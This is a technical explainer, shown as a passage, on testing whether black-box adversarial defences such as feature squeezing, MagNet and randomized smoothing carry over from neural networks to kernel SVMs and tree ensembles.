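# Evaluating black-box adversarial defences across different families of classifier

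## Black-box defences and the three families of classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a record of network traffic, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004 and against neural networks in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

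Many defences against these attacks change the model by retraining it or rebuilding some of its layers. A black-box defence leaves the model unchanged and works from its inputs and outputs, sometimes with the training data as well. Because such a defence uses nothing inside the model, its designers often conclude that it will protect any classifier. The design alone does not establish this. One way to test it is to attack classifiers that compute their predictions in different ways, each with and without the defence, and check whether the defence helps every time. Neural networks, kernel support vector machines (kernel SVMs) and tree ensembles are good test cases because they differ sharply in how they turn an input into a score.

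### Budgets, radii and accuracies

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define an adversarial example for a classifier f at an input x as any other input x̃ with f(x̃) ≠ f(x). Nothing in that definition limits the size of the change, so an evaluator has to add a limit. This is the perturbation budget ε. Writing δ for the change x̃ − x, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in a stated norm, and most papers use one of two:

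- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|, the largest change to any single feature.

The choice matters more than it may seem. Take a 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both norms. The overall shift is the smaller change in L∞ and the larger one in L2, so a budget without its norm is meaningless. (Image papers often write ε as a fraction of 255, the number of steps in a pixel's brightness scale; 8/255 is a common value.)

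The robustness radius of a model f at an input x is the size of the smallest change to x that alters the predicted label, ρ(f, x) = min ‖x − x̃‖ over all x̃ with f(x̃) ≠ f(x). It is the distance from x to the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model labels correctly. For robust accuracy, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use the formula

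1 − P(there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y),

where y is the true label. At ε = 0 this is just clean accuracy. At a larger ε an input counts only if the model labels it correctly and its robustness radius exceeds ε. In practice nobody checks every δ. An evaluator runs an attack, and when the attack finds nothing there may still be something to find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, unless the attack is exact, meaning that it provably finds the smallest label-changing perturbation.

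*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts defences that come without a proof into robust training, input purification, and detection. A detector rejects inputs it classifies as manipulated instead of trying to correct their labels. The protected system can therefore answer "reject" as well as give a label, so anyone who reports its accuracy needs a rule for counting the clean inputs it rejects.

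### Two meanings of "black-box"

The "black-box" in "black-box defence" refers to the defender's limited access to the model. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022), the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) works within the same limit, assuming that the model's owner will share neither parameters nor training data. Its method queries the model, trains a surrogate model to imitate the answers, and builds the defence on the surrogate.

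In "black-box attack", "black-box" describes the attacker's limited knowledge of the model. NIST describes a black-box attacker as one who can query the model and knows little or nothing else about it, whereas a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST divides black-box attacks by what the queries return. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence values, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. The title of *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also refers to the attacker, as the paper tests published defences against black-box adversaries. How much information each defence has about its model is a separate matter.

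Either kind of defence can face either kind of attack. The hard case for a black-box defence is a white-box attacker, who knows the model and the defence in full, while the defence uses only the model's outputs. A reader could easily confuse what the defence can access with what the attacker can access. For example, the defence in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) is "model-agnostic" because it places no restriction on the architecture or training of the model it protects, but the paper's evaluation is "black-box" because the attacker sees only labels. Good results in that evaluation would support a claim about attackers with query access, but not about attackers who know more.

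The term "grey-box" is even looser. NIST uses it for everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain*, use it for an attacker with partial knowledge of the system, and add that real attackers usually know nothing about the defence. An attack on the model alone, by someone who does not know a defence is present, is more plainly called a defence-unaware attack.

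### How each family computes a label

Classifiers in all three families compute a continuous score, and the label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold or, with several classes, on which class has the highest score. The attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) follows the gradient of this score, the list of slopes that gives how fast the score changes as each feature changes. A small shift of the threshold would undo a narrow success, so the attack keeps pushing the score towards the wrong class after crossing the threshold, within a maximum distance from the original input, until it makes no further progress. The method needs a score with usable slopes, and the families differ in whether they provide one.

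**Neural networks.** A neural network is a composition of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. With one hidden layer and the S-shaped function s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the score before the final squashing is

h(x) = Σ_k w_k s(Σ_j v_kj x_j + b_k) + b,

and a deep network repeats the pattern many times. Every step is differentiable, at least almost everywhere, so the chain rule yields the gradient at about the cost of a prediction. Picture rolling country in which height is the score and the shoreline is the decision boundary: a walker can feel almost anywhere which way is down. The boundary is a smooth curved surface, or, in networks built from the popular ReLU function (which replaces negative values by zero), a great many flat pieces joined at creases. The network outputs one number per class, and software usually converts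 these into probabilities that sum to one. Gradients are useful by default, though a defence can spoil them without removing any adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking.

**Kernel SVMs.** A kernel SVM compares the input with stored training points. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the score is

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) + b.

Here x_i is a training point, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), α_i is a weight that training sets to zero for many of the points, b is an offset, and γ controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Each positive point with a nonzero weight raises the output around it, and each negative one lowers it. The predicted label is the sign of this raw output, which is not a probability. The boundary is smooth and can close around a cluster. Far from all the training data, the exponentials vanish, leaving only b, so the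 whole outer region gets one label.

The gradient exists everywhere, but how useful it is depends on γ. Consider one feature and two stored points, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 1, with equal weights of 1 and b = 0. By symmetry the boundary lies at 0.5 for every γ, so the robustness radius at x = 0 is 0.5. The slope there is −2γe^(−γ), which is about −0.74 for γ = 1 and about −7 × 10⁻⁴² for γ = 100. At γ = 100, an attack whose steps are proportional to the slope barely moves. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) showed the same effect on a small two-feature dataset. Models with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both reached 100% test accuracy, but the γ = 10,000 model had flat regions where the attack got stuck or wandered away from the boundary.

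A table in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists SVMs as not differentiable, while Biggio and colleagues write out the gradient. Any classifier's label changes abruptly between classes, so it has no useful derivative. But the score that an RBF-kernel SVM uses to choose the label is smooth, and an attacker who can compute that score needs nothing more for a gradient-based attack.

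**Tree ensembles.** A decision tree applies a series of tests of the form "is feature i below τ?" and ends at a leaf that holds a number. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) defines the ensemble's score as the sum of the leaf values that the input x reaches, one per tree, and the sign of the score gives the label. With more than two classes, each leaf holds a vector, and the largest entry of the summed vector gives the label. A random forest averages separately trained trees, while a boosted ensemble such as XGBoost adds trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

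Each question concerns one feature, so the questions cut the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the score is constant inside each box. The decision boundary follows some of the boxes' faces, so it is made of flat pieces that meet at right angles. Yang and colleagues bound the number of boxes by L^T for T trees with L leaves each, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100 trees of eight leaves. Even if the ensemble outputs a vote share or a probability, that score changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero inside every box and undefined where it jumps. At x = 0.499, a tree that splits at 0.5 has a slope of zero but a robustness radius of only 0.001. XGBoost can therefore look almost invulnerable to an attack that estimates slopes from queries but not to a random search, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) found.

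### Why success on one family is weak evidence about another

The families can have similar accuracy on clean data and still have very different radii. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and their boosted trees, random forest, neural network and RBF-kernel SVM all had test errors between 0.20% and 0.25%. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, the tree ensembles needed the smallest perturbations in every norm, and the SVM seemed the hardest to fool. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because the attack on the trees was exact while the attacks on the network and the SVM were not.

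A classifier's radius affects how well a defence works, even if the defence doesn't use the model's internals. Suppose the defence removes most of a perturbation from the input but leaves a residue of L2 norm 0.1. A classifier with a radius of 0.5 at the clean input is certain to return its original label, but one with a radius of 0.02 may not. Attacks on a brittle model are also harder to detect, because a tiny change is enough to fool it.

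Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is not a black-box defence, but its results show that a defence can work better for some families of classifier than for others. It is the standard way to harden neural networks, and Yadav and colleagues found that an approximate version they derived for kernel machines made those more robust too. Yang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it appears ineffective for nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues did harden boosted trees against attacks that alter a limited number of pixels, but the same trees became easier to fool in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

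The ranking of attacks can also change between families of classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images on a neural network and gave them to classifiers that use hand-designed edge features, including a kernel SVM and a decision tree. Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. A one-step attack did more damage to all the classical models than the iterative attack that normally beats it on neural networks. An evaluator who chooses an attack by its record on neural networks may therefore choose the weaker one for other classifiers.

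Even classifiers in the same family can differ widely in robustness. Yadav and colleagues compared two kernel machines on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Both had the same form of prediction rule and the same Gaussian (RBF) kernel, but they differed in training loss and tuning. At ε = 40/255, the one trained with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, while the SVM kept 16.2%.

### Two published definitions of a general defence

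Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, require three properties of a fully model-agnostic defence:

- **Unintrusive:** it does not modify the model's internal state, such as its weights, its number of hidden layers or the size of its input.
- **Transferable:** it can move between pre-trained models without modification and give similar levels of robustness on each.
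- **Black-box compatible:** it needs no information about the model beyond the output decision.

The mention of hidden layers suggests they had neural networks in mind, though the properties don't exclude an SVM or a forest. They say their defence, which cleans inputs before they reach the classifier, is black-box compatible only on simple image datasets.

In the 2021 preprint that introduced the BAARD detector, Chang and colleagues call a defence general if it "works on any classifier regardless of its architecture". They reason that classifiers with different architectures do not share parameters, so a general defence cannot use them. They also want a defence to be "portable", so that it can be used in an automated pipeline where a cloud service picks the model and the user may never learn which kind it picked.

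A defence that works on every architecture cannot rely on model parameters, but a defence that avoids them may still fail. Of the three properties of Vaishnavi and colleagues, a reader can check from the code whether a defence is unintrusive and black-box compatible. Transferability has to be tested by experiment, and "similar levels of robustness" is an awkward criterion because a defence can meet it while barely helping some models. If a defence raises a neural network from 5% robust accuracy to 60% and an SVM from 58% to 60%, the levels match but the SVM has gained almost nothing. The word "any" in the BAARD definition is even harder to test, because experiments cover only a finite set of models and so cannot prove the claim, although they can refute it.

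Neither definition specifies whether the defence may use the training data. BAARD relies on that data, whereas the 2024 universal defence assumes that the owner keeps it private. Someone who rents a model through a commercial interface could therefore use a defence of the second kind, but would need a suitable dataset of their own to use one like BAARD.

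## Checking what the defence takes from the model

Before running any attack, an evaluator should check whether the defence can run on all three families. Some defences that look independent of the model need a probability for every class, a gradient or a hidden layer, and a kernel SVM or a tree ensemble may have none of these. Reading the paper and the code is usually enough to tell.

### The access check

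The check starts with a list of everything the defence reads or changes. For each item, the evaluator notes whether the defence needs it only while someone is building the defence or every time the model classifies an input. The needs at these two stages often differ. For example, a filter may need a network's gradients during its own training but only the input afterwards. The evaluator then goes through the list for each family of classifier.

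| What the defence uses | Neural network | Kernel SVM | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Available | Available | Available |
| Score for each class | Probabilities, and the raw values (logits) behind them | A margin; probabilities need an extra step | Vote shares or summed leaf values, which change in jumps |
| Gradient of the score with respect to the input | Available | Available with an RBF kernel, but sometimes tiny | Zero inside each box, undefined at the jumps |
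| Hidden layers | Available | None | None |
| Training data | If the owner shares it | If the owner shares it | If the owner shares it |
| Retraining on altered data | Possible, but produces a new model | Possible, but produces a new model | Possible, but produces a new model |
| Layout of the input, such as neighbouring pixels | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |

If a family of classifiers lacks something the defence takes from the model, the defence either cannot run or needs a substitute, and the evaluator is then also testing the substitute. Hidden layers have no good substitute. The benchmark by Chang and colleagues includes a detector called LID, which combines a distance measure from every hidden layer of a network, and they could run it only on neural networks. Problems with scores are harder to notice, because every family has some kind of score and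 the code may run without an error.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed a detector that uses only the model's outputs. It runs the model on each input and on a copy simplified by a filter, then compares the two predictions. They should nearly agree on a clean image, because the filter removes only detail that the prediction does not depend on. If the image is adversarial, the filter tends to remove the perturbation, so the prediction for the copy moves back towards the one for the clean image.

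One of their filters reduces the number of brightness levels. To keep i bits per pixel, it replaces each value x between 0 and 1 by

round((2^i − 1)x) / (2^i − 1).

A one-bit filter makes every pixel black or white, so a pixel that an attacker raised from 0.1 to 0.4 becomes 0. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks. The filters work against different attacks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the one-bit filter raised a network's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from a strong L∞ attack. On images from a related attack that changes a few pixels by a lot, accuracy stayed at 0% with the one-bit filter but rose to 67% or 59% with a 3 × 3 median filter, depending on the attacker's target class.

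The detector therefore combines several filters. Writing g(x) for the vector of class probabilities and q_k for the filters, its score is

s(x) = max_k ‖g(x) − g(q_k(x))‖₁,

the largest total change in the probabilities that any filter causes. The score runs from 0 to 2, and the detector rejects inputs above a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed it, which takes no adversarial examples. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, it caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 85.9% on ImageNet (larger ones). An attacker who does know can get past it, as *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed.

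All three protected models were convolutional neural networks. The detector needs class probabilities at prediction time, and median smoothing also needs neighbouring pixels.

### When the scores are margins or votes

The usual way to turn a two-class SVM's raw output f(x), its margin, into a probability is Platt scaling, which fits a slope a and an offset b in

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·f(x) + b))).

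Some programmers instead apply a softmax to the pair (f, −f), which gives the same curve with the parameters fixed at a = 2 and b = 0. This choice matters for feature squeezing, even though the predicted label stays the same whenever b = 0.

Suppose the filter moves one input's margin from 3 to 1, which leaves its label unchanged, and another's from 0.4 to −0.4, which flips its label. With a = 1 and b = 0, the squeezing scores are 0.44 and 0.39, so the first input looks more suspicious. With a = 5 and b = 0, they are 0.01 and 1.52, so the second looks far more suspicious. Because the order reverses, no change of threshold can make the two detectors equivalent. Anyone who reports feature squeezing on an SVM has to say how they produced the probabilities, because that step affects which inputs the detector rejects.

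Software can add a further change without the evaluator noticing. The Python library scikit-learn offers a calibration wrapper that, by default, fits several copies of the classifier to different parts of the training data and averages their calibrated probabilities, according to its *sklearn.calibration.CalibratedClassifierCV* page. The scores then no longer come from the SVM that the evaluator trained. Probabilities and labels can also disagree. *predict_proba() for SVC produces incorrect results for binary classification*, a bug report reposted by Lightrun, describes an SVM that predicts class 0 while giving class 1 the higher probability. If the attack targets the label and the detector uses the probabilities, they are working with slightly different classifiers.

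The cleanest solution is to keep the trained SVM fixed, fit a and b on held-out data, and treat the SVM and its scaling together as the model, with and without the defence. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide describes how to check calibration by plotting how often the positive class occurs against the predicted probability. The guide also notes that a lower Brier loss, a common measure of error in predicted probabilities, does not necessarily mean better calibration.

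Random forests raise a different problem, because their probabilities can change in steps larger than the detector's threshold. If each of 100 trees casts a whole vote, as happens when every leaf contains training points of a single class, the probabilities are multiples of 0.01. One changed vote moves 0.01 from one class to another, so the squeezing score can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0029 for their combined detector on MNIST. On this forest, that threshold would reject every input for which a filter changes even one vote.

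Choosing a new threshold on clean data helps, but a forest's scores move in steps of one vote, so the detector may still miss its target false-positive rate. Suppose the filters change at least one vote on 12% of clean inputs and at least two on 3%. Any threshold below 0.02 then rejects 12% of clean inputs, a threshold of 0.02 rejects 3%, and no threshold gives a rate in between. A detector with a 5% target therefore reaches 3% on the forest but close to 5% on a network, and this gap causes some of the difference in detection. An evaluator should report the false-positive rate that each model actually reached. More trees make the steps smaller, and boosted ensembles usually have many more distinct scores because their leaves hold unequal values.

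The filter also acts differently on trees, because a tree's output changes only if the filter moves a feature across a split. If a tree splits at 0.5 and an attacker moves a pixel from 0.499 to 0.501, the one-bit filter turns 0.501 into 1, which is on the same side of the split. The predictions before and after filtering therefore agree, and the detector misses the attack. If the tree instead split at 0.3 and the attacker moved the pixel from 0.29 to 0.31, the filter would turn 0.31 into 0, moving it back across the split and exposing the change. Whether bit reduction protects a tree therefore depends on where the tree's splits fall relative to the filter's rounding points.

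### MagNet and its two levels of access

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, replaced the fixed filters with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Meng and Chen trained theirs on clean images only, so it should reproduce ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. MagNet uses it in three ways:

- A detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, and rejects x if the error is too large.
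- A second type of detector compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for ae(x), using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
- A reformer passes ae(x) to the classifier in place of x, in the hope that small perturbations disappear on the way.

The paper describes the classifier as a black box because MagNet uses only the output of the classifier's last layer. But the two experiments used different amounts of that output. On MNIST, Meng and Chen left out the probability comparison, so the classifier had to supply only a label. On CIFAR-10 they included it, but the network's probabilities for x and ae(x) were both close to 1 for the same class, which hid the differences. They fixed this by dividing the logits by a temperature T, set to 10 in one detector and 40 in another, before computing the probabilities.

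That makes MagNet's MNIST version much more portable than its CIFAR-10 version. Vaishnavi and colleagues list MagNet as black-box compatible, but the CIFAR-10 version needs more than the model's output decision, which is all their definition allows a defence to use.

The temperature step can work badly on a forest. Dividing logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. If all 100 trees vote for the same class, the probabilities are (1, 0), and they stay (1, 0) with T = 40. If one tree changes its vote, the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), and the step changes them to roughly (0.53, 0.47). Meng and Chen added the step to make small differences visible in a network, but on this forest it would exaggerate the smallest possible difference.

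The reconstruction detector does not have this problem because it does not use the classifier, so its output for a given input is the same whichever model it protects. Its detection rate can still vary between families, because the perturbations that fool a brittle model may be too small to raise the reconstruction error.

MagNet was tested with the L2 version of a strong attack, against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. It raised the proportion of adversarial inputs correctly classified or rejected from 0% to 99.5% on MNIST and from 0% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports a later attack that defeated MagNet by taking the defence into account. Both protected models were convolutional networks, and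 Meng and Chen claim only that MagNet can protect "a wide range of neural networks".

### Filters that need images

Median smoothing suits images because neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same object. It makes no sense for the tables that SVMs and tree ensembles often work on, where each column holds a different measured quantity. Neighbouring columns may hold a person's age and their bank balance, and the column order is arbitrary. The convolutional autoencoders in MagNet also rely on neighbouring values being related, although an evaluator could replace them with fully connected ones.

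Reducing the number of levels does carry over from images to other data, since it only requires rounding each feature. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) applies it to malware classifiers. The strongest adaptive attack in that paper succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the query-based Square attack 24.3%. In a table with mixed units, however, someone has to choose a rounding step for each column, whereas an image needs only one because its pixels share a brightness scale.

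Chang and colleagues note that feature squeezing could be adapted to any numerical data and to classifiers other than neural networks, but they ran it only on images. For SVMs and trees on tabular data, they compared BAARD only with MagNet and region-based classification, which takes a vote over random points around the input. A ranking on those models therefore covers fewer defences than a ranking on image networks, and an average rank across all families would combine ranks taken from different numbers of defences.

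### An autoencoder trained through the classifier

Vaishnavi and colleagues also put an autoencoder in front of the classifier, but trained it against an attacker who knows it is there. If F_θ is the classifier and G_φ the autoencoder, the protected system computes F_θ(G_φ(x)). Training keeps the classifier's parameters θ fixed and solves

min_φ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(F_θ(G_φ(x + δ)), y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations, L is the classification loss and E is the average over training examples. The inner maximisation is an attack on the whole pipeline: it looks for the perturbation that does most damage after the autoencoder has done its work. The outer minimisation then adjusts the autoencoder to reduce that damage.

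With this loss alone, the autoencoder produced images that no person could recognise. The classifiers used in training could still label them, but a network not used in training could not. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore added a second term, λ times the mean squared difference between the autoencoder's output and the original clean image, which pushes the output towards ordinary images.

They tested the autoencoder on networks that had not been used to train it. For MNIST, they trained it with two convolutional networks and then attached it to a fully connected one. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they trained it with one network and tested it on a fully connected one. They attacked the full pipeline using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient, with 100 steps and 50 random restarts. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and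 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Protection of the unseen network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0% | 89.74% | 4.33% |
| Adversarial training of that network | 93.32% | 71.76% | 79.11% | 61.28% |
| Autoencoder, classification loss only | 28.75% | 11.85% | 33.60% | 22.54% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction loss only | 98.21% | 82.17% | 88.38% | 28.71% |
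| Autoencoder, both losses | 98.12% | 85.33% | 74.44% | 49.67% |

With both losses, the defence raised robust accuracy by 85.33 percentage points on MNIST and 45.34 on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST result is impressive because the defence beat adversarial training without reducing clean accuracy. But the reconstruction loss alone achieved nearly as much, which Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST the defence lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, and adversarial training gave higher clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the autoencoder protected the networks it had trained with about as well as adversarial training did, but the protection did not carry over to other networks.

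Every model in these experiments was a neural network, so the results are not evidence about SVMs or trees. Vaishnavi and colleagues varied the architecture to show that the defence does not depend on it, and for simple images the evidence is good across the networks they tested. "Model-agnostic" here means that one autoencoder can serve several networks trained on the same simple dataset.

The access check also shows why the defence would be awkward to extend to trees. Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge that training needs the classifier's loss gradients, and suggest estimating them by querying the classifier with slightly different inputs. On a tree ensemble, such a small change usually crosses no split, so the estimate is zero and the autoencoder learns nothing from it. An evaluator could still train the autoencoder on neural networks and then place it in front of a forest, since this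 step needs only the forest's label. Whether this would help is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

### A wrapper that needs gradients for every query

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that requires no retraining or changes to the classifier. It keeps the predicted label but changes the probabilities that users receive. Many attackers with query access try to shrink the gap between the two highest probabilities, so the defence chooses probabilities that mislead them about which direction will do so. On a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the L2 Square attack from 87.76% to 4.15%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

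From outside, this looks like a black-box defence, since it only edits the output. To choose the misleading direction, however, it computes

−JᵀJ ∇_z f,

where z is the vector of logits, f is the probability gap and J is the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every input feature. The defence needs J for each query it answers. The owner of a neural network can supply it, but someone who rents a model through a commercial interface cannot. In the title, "black-box" refers to the attacker.

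On a tree ensemble, J is zero almost everywhere, so the target direction is also zero and the method has no basis for choosing between sets of altered probabilities. The supporting theorems do not apply either, because they assume that the probability gap changes continuously with the input. An RBF-kernel SVM passes this part of the check because its margins have usable gradients, which its owner can calculate from the stored support vectors.

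When the SVM has only two classes, the formula that Javeri and colleagues use gives the gradient that the attacker sees, with respect to the logits, as 2p(1 − p) times (1, −1), where p is the returned probability of the predicted class. Under this approximation, the method can shrink the gradient by changing p but cannot change its direction. Two-class tables are a common test bed for SVMs, so an evaluator could easily pick a dataset on which the method's main mechanism, changing the gradient's direction, is missing.

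Javeri and colleagues tested their defence on two residual networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The ranking of defences changed even among these three models. Their defence was the best against five of six attacks on the ResNet-18, but a rival defence did better against three of five attacks on the transformer.

### Defences that train new models

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sorts defences by whether they change the training process, change the model's internal structure or add an external module. Feature squeezing and MagNet are external modules. An evaluator can switch either one on or off around the same trained model, so any difference in robust accuracy is due to the module. If a defence requires retraining, the comparison no longer isolates its effect, because the defended and undefended models are different models.

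Some defences marketed as general still require retraining. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) say in *Athena* that defences built with their framework are not tied to a particular classifier. *Athena* transforms the training data in many ways, for example by rotating or denoising the images, trains a separate classifier on each version and combines their outputs. These classifiers can in principle come from any family. But the user needs the training data and the resources to train dozens of models (the study examined 72 transformations for MNIST), and the method does not protect an existing model without these additional classifiers.

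The defence in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, or RESSAP, goes further in this direction than its "model-agnostic" label suggests. It starts from a trained classifier and measures how much its accuracy drops when each feature is shuffled or has noise added to it. This requires only predicted labels, which every family of classifier provides. RESSAP then uses these measurements to choose subsets of the features, adds noise to the training data and trains a new classifier on each subset. For each input, it runs a random selection of the new classifiers and adds up their class probabilities. It does not use the original model to answer queries. If the new classifiers are SVMs, the problem of turning margins into probabilities arises again.

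The evaluation used one SVM and 600 synthetic data points with ten features. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.49%, while clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.5%. The comparison is between two different classifiers, one of which fits the data better, so a fairer baseline would be an ensemble of the same size trained without the protective steps. The paper partly addresses this by removing one step at a time. Without feature selection, the success rate was 51.45%, so much of the improvement came from the ensemble, the noise and the random choice of members. RESSAP passes the access check for neural networks and tree ensembles, but the paper reports no results for them.

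## A guarantee for any classifier from voting over noisy copies

A defence that needs only the predicted label passes the access check for all three families. One such defence makes many noisy copies of each input, runs the model on every copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian, a proof guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, whichever model labels the copies. That size depends on the model and can differ a great deal between families.

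### Voting over a box

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, began with an MNIST image of a 0. They made adversarial versions that a network labelled 1 to 9, and drew 10,000 random points from a box around each. For most versions, the network labelled the majority of these points 0. The attacks had stopped just past the decision boundary, so most of the box still lay on the correct side.

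Region-based classification draws 1,000 points uniformly from a box around the input x, containing all y with |y_j − x_j| ≤ r for every feature j, and returns the majority label among the network's predictions for those points. To choose r, the procedure widens the box in steps of 0.01 and keeps the largest value at which accuracy on clean validation images is no lower than the plain network's. This gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy unchanged at 99.4% and 90.1%. The procedure requires no retraining and no adversarial examples.

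Voting cut the success rate of a strong targeted L2 attack from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. But the attack looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network without voting, so it stopped close to the decision boundary, where voting works best. When Cao and Gong made the same attack continue further past the boundary, it succeeded every time on both datasets, but needed perturbations about 70% larger on MNIST and 100% larger on CIFAR-10. Voting therefore made attacks harder, but the method gives no way to calculate how large a perturbation it can withstand.

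### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied that number for a vote under Gaussian noise. Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be noise drawn independently for each feature with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

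g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f gives the top class to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, and p > 1/2. Then g returns that class for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of that distribution lies. R is a certified radius for g, not for f.

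The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts the whole cloud by δ. All we know about f is that it gives class A to a share p of the original cloud, so we look for the function that meets this condition and does worst on the shifted cloud. That function spends its share p on the points that the shift makes rarest relative to before, which are the points furthest back against the direction of δ. They fill a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is ‖δ‖₂ closer to this boundary, and the share labelled A is

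Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certificate.

The argument takes the worst case over all functions, including discontinuous ones, so it covers a neural network, a kernel SVM and a forest. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from p alone, because the worst-case function is consistent with p and changes its answer just beyond R.

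With σ = 0.25, R is about 0.32 when p = 0.90 but only about 0.06 when p = 0.60. Nobody knows p exactly, so the procedure estimates it from votes. It uses a small batch of copies to choose the class, then a larger, fresh batch to compute a lower confidence bound on p. The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less.

At an error rate of 0.001, 900 votes out of 1,000 give a bound of about 0.87, so R is about 0.28, not 0.32. If all 1,000 votes agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993 and R ≈ 0.62. This is the largest radius any model can get from 1,000 votes at this noise level, even if it gives every input the same label. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius rises to about 0.95.

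### Why the radius differs between families

The theorem holds for every family of classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the base model labels noisy inputs correctly. Models trained on clean data often mislabel them, for reasons that depend on the family.

A tree trained on MNIST might test whether a background pixel is above 0.02. This works well on clean images, where background pixels are exactly 0. But noise with σ = 0.25 pushes one above 0.02 in about 47% of copies, so the test result becomes nearly random.

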